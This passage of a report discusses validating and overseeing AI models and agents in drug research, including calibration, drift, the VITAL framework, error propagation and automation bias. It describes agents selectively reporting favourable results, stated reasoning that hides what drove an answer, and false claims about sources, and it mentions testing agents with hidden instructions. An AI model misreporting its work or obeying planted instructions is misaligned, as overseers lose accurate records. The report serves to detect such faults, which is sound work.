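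A workable solution is to give the agent its own account and record the agent, its version and the person who started the task in the audit trail. Wherever a rule requires a signature, the agent stops and a person signs. The signature's stated meaning should be accurate. If the toxicologist compared the 40 corrections with the laboratory's original results, she can sign for "review" but shouldn't sign as the author.

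If a reviewer signed without opening the items she was approving, the record would meet every formal requirement and still mislead an inspector. The company should therefore log which items each reviewer opens and for how long. A log showing 40 approvals in 20 seconds would be good evidence of inattention, though longer viewing times wouldn't prove that the reviewer paid attention.

Agents make some of the other principles harder to follow. An agent might run a toxicity model on five slightly different versions of a request and report only the most favourable result. Inspectors treat it as a serious breach when a laboratory repeats a test until it passes and hides the failures, so the company should keep all five results. A summary that the agent writes at the end isn't contemporaneous, so separate software should log each step as it happens.

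A supplier may retire a language model long before a company can discard the records that depend on it. The company will still have the old outputs, but it won't be able to run the model again. For important uses, the company should negotiate continued access or choose a model that it can store itself.

### Reproducing, tracing and explaining

Reproducing an output means running the same version on the same input and getting the same result. The toxicity model should return 12% for K-214 every time. A language model's wording or search order may vary between runs, so Burugupalli and colleagues suggest checking whether the important outcomes stay the same and the agent stays within its limits. Reproducibility is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

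Tracing means following a claim back to its evidence. If the agent writes that a compound related to K-214 harmed rats in an earlier study, the toxicologist can open the report and check whether it supports the claim, but she can't tell from this whether the agent based its recommendation on that study or ignored three others.

Explaining an output means finding out what caused it. With the toxicity model, a chemist can delete one chlorine atom from the structure, run the model again and see whether the predicted risk falls. Niazi notes growing interest in two methods that automate this kind of analysis. SHAP estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to a prediction, and LIME builds a simple approximation of the model around a single case. Both describe how the model behaves, which may differ from how the compound affects the liver. For example, the model may respond to chlorine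 only because one family of toxic compounds in its training data happened to contain it.

Asking a language model to explain an answer may not reveal the process that produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models questions with a hint about the answer. When the models used the hint, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company shouldn't assume that without testing.

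The agent's stated reasoning therefore belongs in the record as part of its output, not as an explanation of that output. The log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did because separate software writes it. If the agent claims to have weighed three animal studies and the log shows that it opened only one, the toxicologist knows the claim is false. The log can't show her how the agent interpreted the studies it opened.

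### Testing on unfamiliar cases

A fair test uses data the model wasn't trained on, but the result depends heavily on how the company chooses those data. Chemists make compounds in series of similar molecules, so if the company picks test compounds at random, most will closely resemble compounds in the training data, and the model can score well by memorizing those. Ventura warns that a model may separate active from inactive molecules in a database and still fail on a new chemical family, laboratory or assay.

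The team should test the liver model in three ways, holding back an entire chemical family in one test, all the results from one laboratory in another, and everything measured after a certain date in the third. If the model does well on later compounds but badly on a new family, chemists can use it for their current series but should be wary when they start another.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that built an AI tool to rate the risk of reported production problems. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. But when Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one packaging site had never received a high-risk rating.

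The tool was trained on data from a factory that makes sterile medicines, and it used words such as "sterile" to rate how serious a problem was. When reports from a packaging site lacked those words, it rated the problems low or medium, although some should have been rated high. This account comes from one consultant, who gives no figures. A test on data from the packaging site should have exposed the fault before anyone relied on the tool. The company now requires a formal assessment before using it at a new site.

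The next test is to make small changes to the input. Chemists can write the same molecule as several SMILES strings, for instance, and the predicted toxicity should be the same for all of them. Adding a group known to damage the liver should change the prediction. For an agent, the team can reword the request, remove a data source, supply two contradictory reports, or hide an instruction in a document to see whether the agent obeys it.

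The team should also repeat identical requests. If an agent makes the same recommendation in all 20 runs, it could still make a different one up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

The company then has to define the model's applicability domain, the range of inputs on which tests have shown its predictions to be reliable. One common measure is the Tanimoto similarity between a new compound and its nearest neighbour in the training data:

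similarity = features that both molecules have / features that either molecule has

K-214 has 40 structural features, its nearest neighbour has 35, and they share 18. The similarity is 18 / (40 + 35 − 18), or 0.32. The team can choose a limit by plotting the model's errors on held-back compounds against similarity and seeing where errors become too frequent. In this example, that happens below 0.40.

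A compound can pass this check and still get a bad prediction, because two nearly identical molecules sometimes behave very differently. The training data may also contain too few examples of the desired result. Ventura describes work by Puszkarska and colleagues, who trained a model on 125 peptides that act on two hormone receptors and used it to design 15 more. Several peptides designed to activate both receptors were more potent than any in the training data. Those designed to activate only the glucagon receptor failed, probably because the training data included few such peptides.

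### A calibration example

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Among compounds to which it gives a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to be toxic. Suppose the kidney team tests its model on 400 compounds that it held back from training:

| Average predicted risk | Compounds | Toxic in the laboratory | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 5 points |
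| 30% | 100 | 36 | 36% | 6 points |
| 60% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 5 points |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |

The team can summarise the result by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size. Statisticians call this the expected calibration error:

(200 × 5 + 100 × 6 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 20) / 400 = 6.75 percentage points

The model has two different problems that don't show in the average, which looks tolerable. It greatly overestimates the risk of the 40 compounds it rates most dangerous. If the team rejected them all, it would discard 12 harmless compounds when it expected to discard four. The model also underestimates the risk of the 200 low-risk compounds, which is a smaller but more dangerous error. If the team sent them all on without a liver-cell test, 30 would be toxic when the team expected 20.

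The team can correct the probabilities by treating a prediction of about 10% as 15%, then check the correction on fresh data. The 15% in K-214's record comes from this test. But the correction holds only for compounds like the 400 in the test. K-214 is unlike them, so its true risk could be much higher, and the toxicologist was right to want a measurement.

A well-calibrated model may still not help chemists choose between compounds. If a model assigned a 32% risk to every compound in this test, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but chemists couldn't use it to decide which ones to avoid. The team therefore also needs to measure how well the model ranks compounds, for example with the AUC. If an agent's output includes a confidence percentage, the team can check it in the same way.

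### Drift and updates

A model that passes all these tests can get worse later because the work around it changes. According to Brendan Cuddy of EMA, manufacturers want guidance on managing this drift. Niazi describes systems that compare a model's performance with preset limits and raise an alert when the performance crosses one.

Changes in the inputs are the quickest to detect. If the share of compounds outside the liver model's applicability domain rises from 5% to 20% in a month, the chemists have probably started a new series. Changes in accuracy take longer to detect because the team has to wait for laboratory results. Suppose 12 of the next 40 compounds the model rates as low-risk turn out to be toxic. If the true rate were still 15%, the chance of seeing 12 or more would be only about 1%, so the team should stop relying on the model until it knows why.

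This check works only if the laboratory tests a random sample of the compounds that the model considers safe. If it tests only the ones that worry a toxicologist, it will overestimate the share that is toxic, and if it tests none, the team won't notice the drift. For models that rank disease targets, results can take years, so the company has to rely mostly on monitoring the inputs.

Updates need a new test even when the supplier describes them as improvements. Suppose the old version of an agent answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and the new version answers 92. The update may have fixed eight mistakes and introduced six others. If two of those six concern heart toxicity, the company might reasonably keep the old version. It can find the new mistakes only by comparing the two versions' answers to each question.

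Regulators often want companies to lock a model, but an agent has more parts that can change than a model alone. Burugupalli and colleagues would retest the agent after a material change to its language model, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use. A company that rents its language model needs a contract that bars the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

### VITAL and ISPE's guidance

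An agent can reach a plausible answer by an unacceptable route, and a test of final answers alone will miss this. Burugupalli and colleagues' VITAL framework (Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence) therefore examines every step of a run as well as the result.

The researchers reviewed 113 publications and other documents, compared seven groups of regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts between January and March 2026. They then refined the framework in workshops. Of the 113 sources, 87% raised model drift and continuous learning as a problem for validation, but only five raised limits on autonomy and approval gates. There is therefore little research on where an agent should stop for approval.

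VITAL groups an agent's behaviour into five domains:

| Domain | What testers check | Possible failure in the kidney programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | Whether the agent takes sensible steps in a sensible order | It plans a rat study before checking that the compound dissolves |
| Tool use | Whether it uses permitted tools correctly | It enters a dose in milligrams where the program expects micrograms |
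| Retrieval | Whether it finds and cites the right sources, and ignores instructions hidden in them | It relies on an outdated toxicity report |
| Coordination | Whether agents pass information on intact | The chemistry agent leaves out that the sample was impure |
| Human-agent interaction | Whether people can understand, pause and stop the run | The reviewer sees a recommendation but not the failed search behind it |

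In the last domain, Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A company could test this by planting a failed search in each of ten practice runs and counting how many the reviewers find.

VITAL sets the amount of testing with a risk score:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

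The autonomy score runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. Reversibility, transparency and patient impact are multipliers that start at 1. The first two rise to 1.5 when actions are hard to undo or hard to understand, and patient impact can reach 3. A separate rule sets minimum categories for uses that affect patients. Without it, an agent that only retrieved facts for someone's direct care could score 3 and count as low-risk.

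The researchers applied the score to four uses of agents in clinical development, then repeated the calculation with smaller multipliers:

| Use | Original score | With smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9 (moderate) | 6.1 (moderate) |
| Analysing how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 10.0 (high) | 8.8 (moderate) |
| Proposing ways to speed up slow enrolment | 11.7 (high) | 8.0 (moderate) |
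| Comparing trial designs | 30.4 (very high) | 17.6 (high) |

Three of the four uses moved to a lower category. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the multipliers for illustration and that companies should set their own. A company could therefore choose multipliers to reduce the testing required. The score is useful for starting a discussion of an agent's risks, but someone outside the project should approve the multipliers before anyone calculates it.

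Nobody has yet shown that VITAL finds more faults than existing methods. Two of the four examples describe real systems at AstraZeneca and two are illustrative, and the paper reports no test results for any of them. The researchers plan to try the framework on three to five agents over 12 to 18 months. They may measure whether different assessors choose the same risk category, how long decisions take, and what share of known types of failure the tests detect. These are the right things to measure, but AstraZeneca funded the framework, and the trial is to take place there and at IQVIA, whose staff helped to write it. Another organisation should therefore repeat the work.

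ISPE, an engineering society, already publishes a general guide, GAMP 5, to validating computerised systems under GxP, the good-practice rules for laboratory studies, clinical trials and manufacturing. A company following GAMP 5 defines what a system must do, tests it in proportion to the risk, and controls changes until it retires the system. Burugupalli and colleagues argue that this kind of traditional validation relies on scripted tests with predictable results, whereas an AI agent may take different steps each time.

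That criticism is partly fair. GAMP-style testing can show that K-214's audit trail records every change and that the database returns the correct structure, but testers have to watch many runs to learn whether the agent will mention a failed search. However, the second edition of GAMP 5, from 2022, already encourages unscripted testing and has an appendix on machine learning. ISPE also published a separate guide to AI in 2025. Burugupalli and colleagues don't list it among the standards they compare, so they may overstate how much industry guidance leaves out. They do accept GAMP evidence for the predictable parts of a system, and a company would be sensible to use both approaches.

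VITAL also calls for a short record of why the company approved an agent. The record lists the claims that must be true for the approval to stand, the evidence against them, the remaining uncertainties, any serious dissent, and the events that would reopen the decision. For the kidney programme's agent, one such claim might be that it always warns the user when a compound is outside the model's tested range. It gave no warning about K-214, so the company should reopen the approval, even though the toxicologist caught the problem in time.

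## How errors spread and how many a human check catches

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), first published by the trade publication PharmaVoice, describes a chemistry agent working on the ordinary question of whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee uses the case to ask what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer.

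The same question could come up in the kidney programme. Suppose the tablet resembles an older drug, and a chemist asks an agent whether that drug harms the liver. Only a few characters in the SMILES string distinguish the older drug from its mirror-image twin, and in this invented example the agent leaves them out.

1. It searches a side-effect database with the shortened string and gets the record for the twin.
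2. That record lists no liver problems, so the agent concludes that the older drug has none.
3. It rates the tablet's liver risk as low, because the tablet's closest relative looks safe.
4. It drops the liver-cell test from the plan and proposes going straight to a rat study.
5. Its summary tells the toxicologist that related compounds show no sign of liver toxicity.

Steps 2 to 5 follow sensibly from the wrong record, so a toxicologist who reads only the summary would find nothing to object to. If she compared the structure in the search with the one on the older drug's label, she would find the mistake in a minute. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists lost mirror-image information among chemistry-specific failures, along with unit errors and mismatched databases.

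Even a correct search can mislead. *MolDeTox* (2026), which tests how well language models can make molecules less toxic, uses a "hepatobiliary disorders" label from the side-effect database SIDER. The label means that someone has associated the molecule with problems such as hepatitis or blocked bile flow. A molecule without the label may be safe, or it may cause problems that nobody has reported yet.

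### How far an error travels

Developers of chemistry agents have often seen this pattern. *ChemOrch* (2025) reports that an invalid SMILES string early in a task could ruin all the reasoning that followed. *Mozi* (2026), which describes a drug-discovery agent, gives a more serious example. If the agent picks a protein form that plays no part in the disease, every later calculation about molecules that bind to it is worthless.

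*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested how an early error affects general-purpose agents. The researchers ran each task twice, once normally and once after changing a single input in the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 cases that the agents got right in the normal run, 286 (55%) went wrong after the change, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct input. Chance explains some of this, since in 47 other cases the agent failed only in the normal run.

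*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which also studied agents outside pharmaceutical work, traced each of 95 failed runs back to its original mistake. The median run had five recorded hops between the mistake and the first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. In one set of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread results after a median of 8.5, though there were only ten cases of misreading. A reviewer who waits for something to look wrong will therefore often step in several steps after the mistake.

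Of the 95 runs, 23 ended with no answer, which is easy to see. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that kept looking up the same compound and never did the calculation it was supposed to do. A chemist would notice that within minutes. The other 72 runs ended with a wrong answer, which is harder to spot.

The evidence against a wrong answer is often in the log. Magentic-One, one of the systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, left contradicting evidence unused in 90% of its failed runs. *Crucible* (2026), a test of agents on chemistry research tasks, gives two examples. In one, a tool rejected four of an agent's eight planned calculations. The agent noted that the remaining results were not enough, filled the gap by scaling a figure from a different shape of the molecule, and submitted an energy twice the reference value.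 In the other, the agent ranked a structure with the wrong molecular formula first and one with the correct formula second, despite a tool's report on the first structure's formula. A reviewer could have caught both errors from the tool results, but probably not from the final answers.

A human checker needs to see different things for different tasks. In *ChemToolAgent* (2024), a chemistry expert classified the mistakes of an earlier agent. On specialised tasks, over 99% of the errors came from the tools, while on general chemistry questions over 90% came from the agent's reasoning. Reading that reasoning would have been a good way to find the reasoning errors but a poor way to find the tool errors. Dividing the work among more agents doesn't reliably reduce errors. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) cites a finding by the developers of AstraZeneca's ChatInvent that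 moving from one agent to several made it more efficient but increased its tool-call errors.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, and that any error spoils the result. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one run in three fails.

Now suppose a person checks the work after every five steps. A block of five steps is sound 90.4% of the time and flawed 9.6% of the time. If the reviewer catches and corrects 80% of flawed blocks, the share of sound blocks rises to:

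0.904 + 0.80 × 0.096 = 0.981

The run has four blocks, so the chance that all of them are sound is 0.981 multiplied by itself four times, or about 93%. The same method gives the other results in this table:

| Arrangement | Runs that finish without an error |
|---|---|
| No check | 67% |
| Check every five steps, catching 20% of flawed blocks | 73% |
| Check every five steps, catching 50% | 82% |
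| Check every five steps, catching 80% | 93% |
| One check at the end, catching 80% of flawed runs | 93% |
| No check, but each step is 99% reliable | 82% |

Halving the agent's error rate helps about as much as adding four checks that each catch half the flawed blocks. A single check at the end works as well as those four checks if the reviewer catches 80% of the flawed runs. She is unlikely to catch that many if she has to find one bad step among 20, and by then the agent may already have ordered a synthesis.

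The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't make another more likely, and that an error the agent makes is no harder than usual for the reviewer to spot. Neither assumption is realistic. An agent's errors may cluster in unfamiliar chemistry, for example. In the extreme case, it would get all 20 steps wrong for 2% of compounds and none wrong for the rest. Each step would still be 98% reliable, but 98% of runs would finish without an error, even with no human check. Clustering therefore makes the 67% too low, although the few bad runs would be wrong at every step and might look consistent.

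Errors that the agent and reviewer share make the result worse. Suppose 10% of runs start with the wrong molecule, and the reviewers see only documents about that molecule. None of the checks will catch the mistake, and the 93% falls to about 83%. Adding reviewers who read the same documents won't help. Four people who each had an independent 80% chance of catching an error would together miss only about one error in 600, but they would miss one in five if they all relied on the same misleading summary.

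### What experiments show about human checkers

The 80% in this example is plausible for some pharmaceutical work. In Dobo and colleagues' survey of impurity assessments, expert reviewers caught about 83% of the mutagens that the software had missed. People do much worse at spotting small particles in vials and, in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, at judging computer-generated poses. None of this work measured how well a person checks an agent's 20-step run.

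Medicine has better experiments on automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with what they believed was an AI system's advice. The researchers had planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 main cases. The radiologists gave the correct assessment this often:

| Radiologists' experience | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
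|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. A reviewer who caught only 20% of flawed blocks would raise the agent's share of clean runs from 67% to 73%.

Explaining a model's output to clinicians may not help them catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without AI. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding images that showed what had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce that drop. An older review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), pooled studies of software that advises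 clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. This is a serious problem for companies that give a person the final say over a better-performing model. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a safety reviewer may be worth having if she catches a few disastrous errors, even if she introduces many small ones.

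Reviewers may also get worse at the task over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

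*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a related effect on learning from a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. This matters for drug companies that expect junior chemists to learn by reviewing an agent's designs, because a chemist who has never planned a difficult synthesis will struggle to tell when an agent has planned one badly.

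Research on people who oversee agents comes mainly from software development. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people used Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They were moving from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which isn't necessarily careless. The data can't show how many errors either group missed.

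*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is more pessimistic. It cites reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, and research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, so it can't show how often such shortcuts let a serious error through. A toxicologist would be taking a similar shortcut by accepting a plan for a rat study because every section of the form is complete.

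### Why good reviewers miss errors

A reviewer may miss an error because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. O'Connell, in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, suggests that drug factories face the same difficulty, because a more reliable system may be harder to oversee when a rare but critical flaw occurs. If an agent improves from one error in 20 outputs to one in 1,000, the company can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors.

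Errors are harder to catch when reviewers have more runs to check. A toxicologist with two hours a day for reviews can spend ten minutes on each of 12 runs or one minute on each of 120, and one minute isn't long enough to open the sources. Goddard and colleagues' review lists workload, time pressure and task complexity among the conditions that may increase automation bias.

When a human check comes late, errors are harder to correct for social as well as technical reasons. Once an agent has designed the compound, booked the laboratory and drafted the study plan, a reviewer who doubts the first database search has to ask colleagues to discard all that work. She may reasonably want stronger evidence of the same mistake than she would have needed on the first day.

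### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step didn't lengthen the task.

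Reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer are more independent, but this improves results only if their judgement is good. The approach suits a question such as whether a compound is likely to harm the liver, because a toxicologist can form a view from the structure and the test results. It is impractical for a 20-step search, which the reviewer would have to repeat to reach her own answer.

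Planted errors keep reviewers alert and let the company measure how many errors its reviewers catch. In experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare items. Most failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert afterwards. The sessions worked by making people more willing to report a target, so a company should expect more false alarms too.

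Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, such as the wrong twin in a database search or a dose in the wrong unit. The company should plant them in practice runs, or in live work only where a lock prevents anyone from acting on them.

A second AI model can check every run without tiring, but it may miss the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

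Suppose a toxicologist catches 80% of the errors in an AI agent's work, and a second model also catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 96%. If the model catches only 40% of the errors she misses, they will catch 88%. A company can make shared misses less likely by giving the second model the original question and data but not the first agent's summary.

Simple programs are often better second checkers than another language model because they fail in different ways. A program can confirm that a formula matches a structure or that a dose is in the right unit. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) suggests that a program could also flag for a chemist every structure that an AI agent wrote or altered itself rather than taking it directly from a tool. When two general-purpose agents extracted molecules from 424 chemistry graphics,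 between 71% and 80% of the wrong ones were structures that the agent had written or altered. The chemist would get many false alarms, since the agents had also written more than 40% of all the molecules, and she would still need another way to find the wrong structures that came straight from a tool.

Fewer, better checks can also catch more errors. If a reviewer divides her time among four checks and catches half the flawed blocks at each, 82% of runs will finish without errors. If she spends all of it on one check and catches 80% of flawed runs, 93% will. Nobody has shown that concentrating a reviewer's time improves her catch rate that much, but a company could test this by planting errors.

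Where a person checks the work matters as much as how long they spend checking it. *Mozi* divides drug discovery into stages and requires the results of each to pass a quality check before the next begins. In the liver example, the most useful place for a person is immediately after the agent identifies the older drug, because a mistake there affects everything else and takes a minute to find. The second most useful is before the agent commits the company to an animal study. Between those points, the agent could work without approval while simple programs check the units and structures. Someone should also read the original request, since in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* 20% of one system's failures began when a managing agent gave the others the wrong task.

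### When a weak check is worse than none

Some critics argue that a weak human check does more harm than no check. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and blame shifts from the people who chose the algorithm to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. He studied government, but a drug company can shift blame in the same way by asking a toxicologist to approve 120 runs a day.

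Even a check that catches only 20% of flawed blocks raises the share of clean runs from 67% to 73%, so Green's critics have a good reply as long as the company changes nothing else. But managers might test the agent less thoroughly because a person will review its work, and accept one that is 96% reliable at each step instead of 98%. With a reviewer who catches half the flawed blocks, 68% of runs would then finish cleanly, almost the same as the better agent achieved with no reviewer. With a reviewer who catches 20%, only 53% would, so the company would have increased the risk, and it could blame the reviewer for the errors.

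Even if managers' behaviour doesn't change, a check can do harm when the reviewer overrules correct answers. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who corrects ten of them and wrongly changes 15 good answers leaves the company with 55 mistakes. The company may still be better off if the ten she corrected were missed liver toxins and the 15 she introduced only lead to unnecessary laboratory tests, which matter far less.

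Green's argument is therefore a good reason to measure checks, but not to abolish them. A company should count the errors its reviewers catch and the changes they wrongly make, and hold the manager who sets their workload responsible for the result. If a check catches few errors, the company can give the reviewer better evidence, move the check or remove it. Until then, it shouldn't count that review as a safeguard when deciding how much to test the agent or what to let it do without approval.
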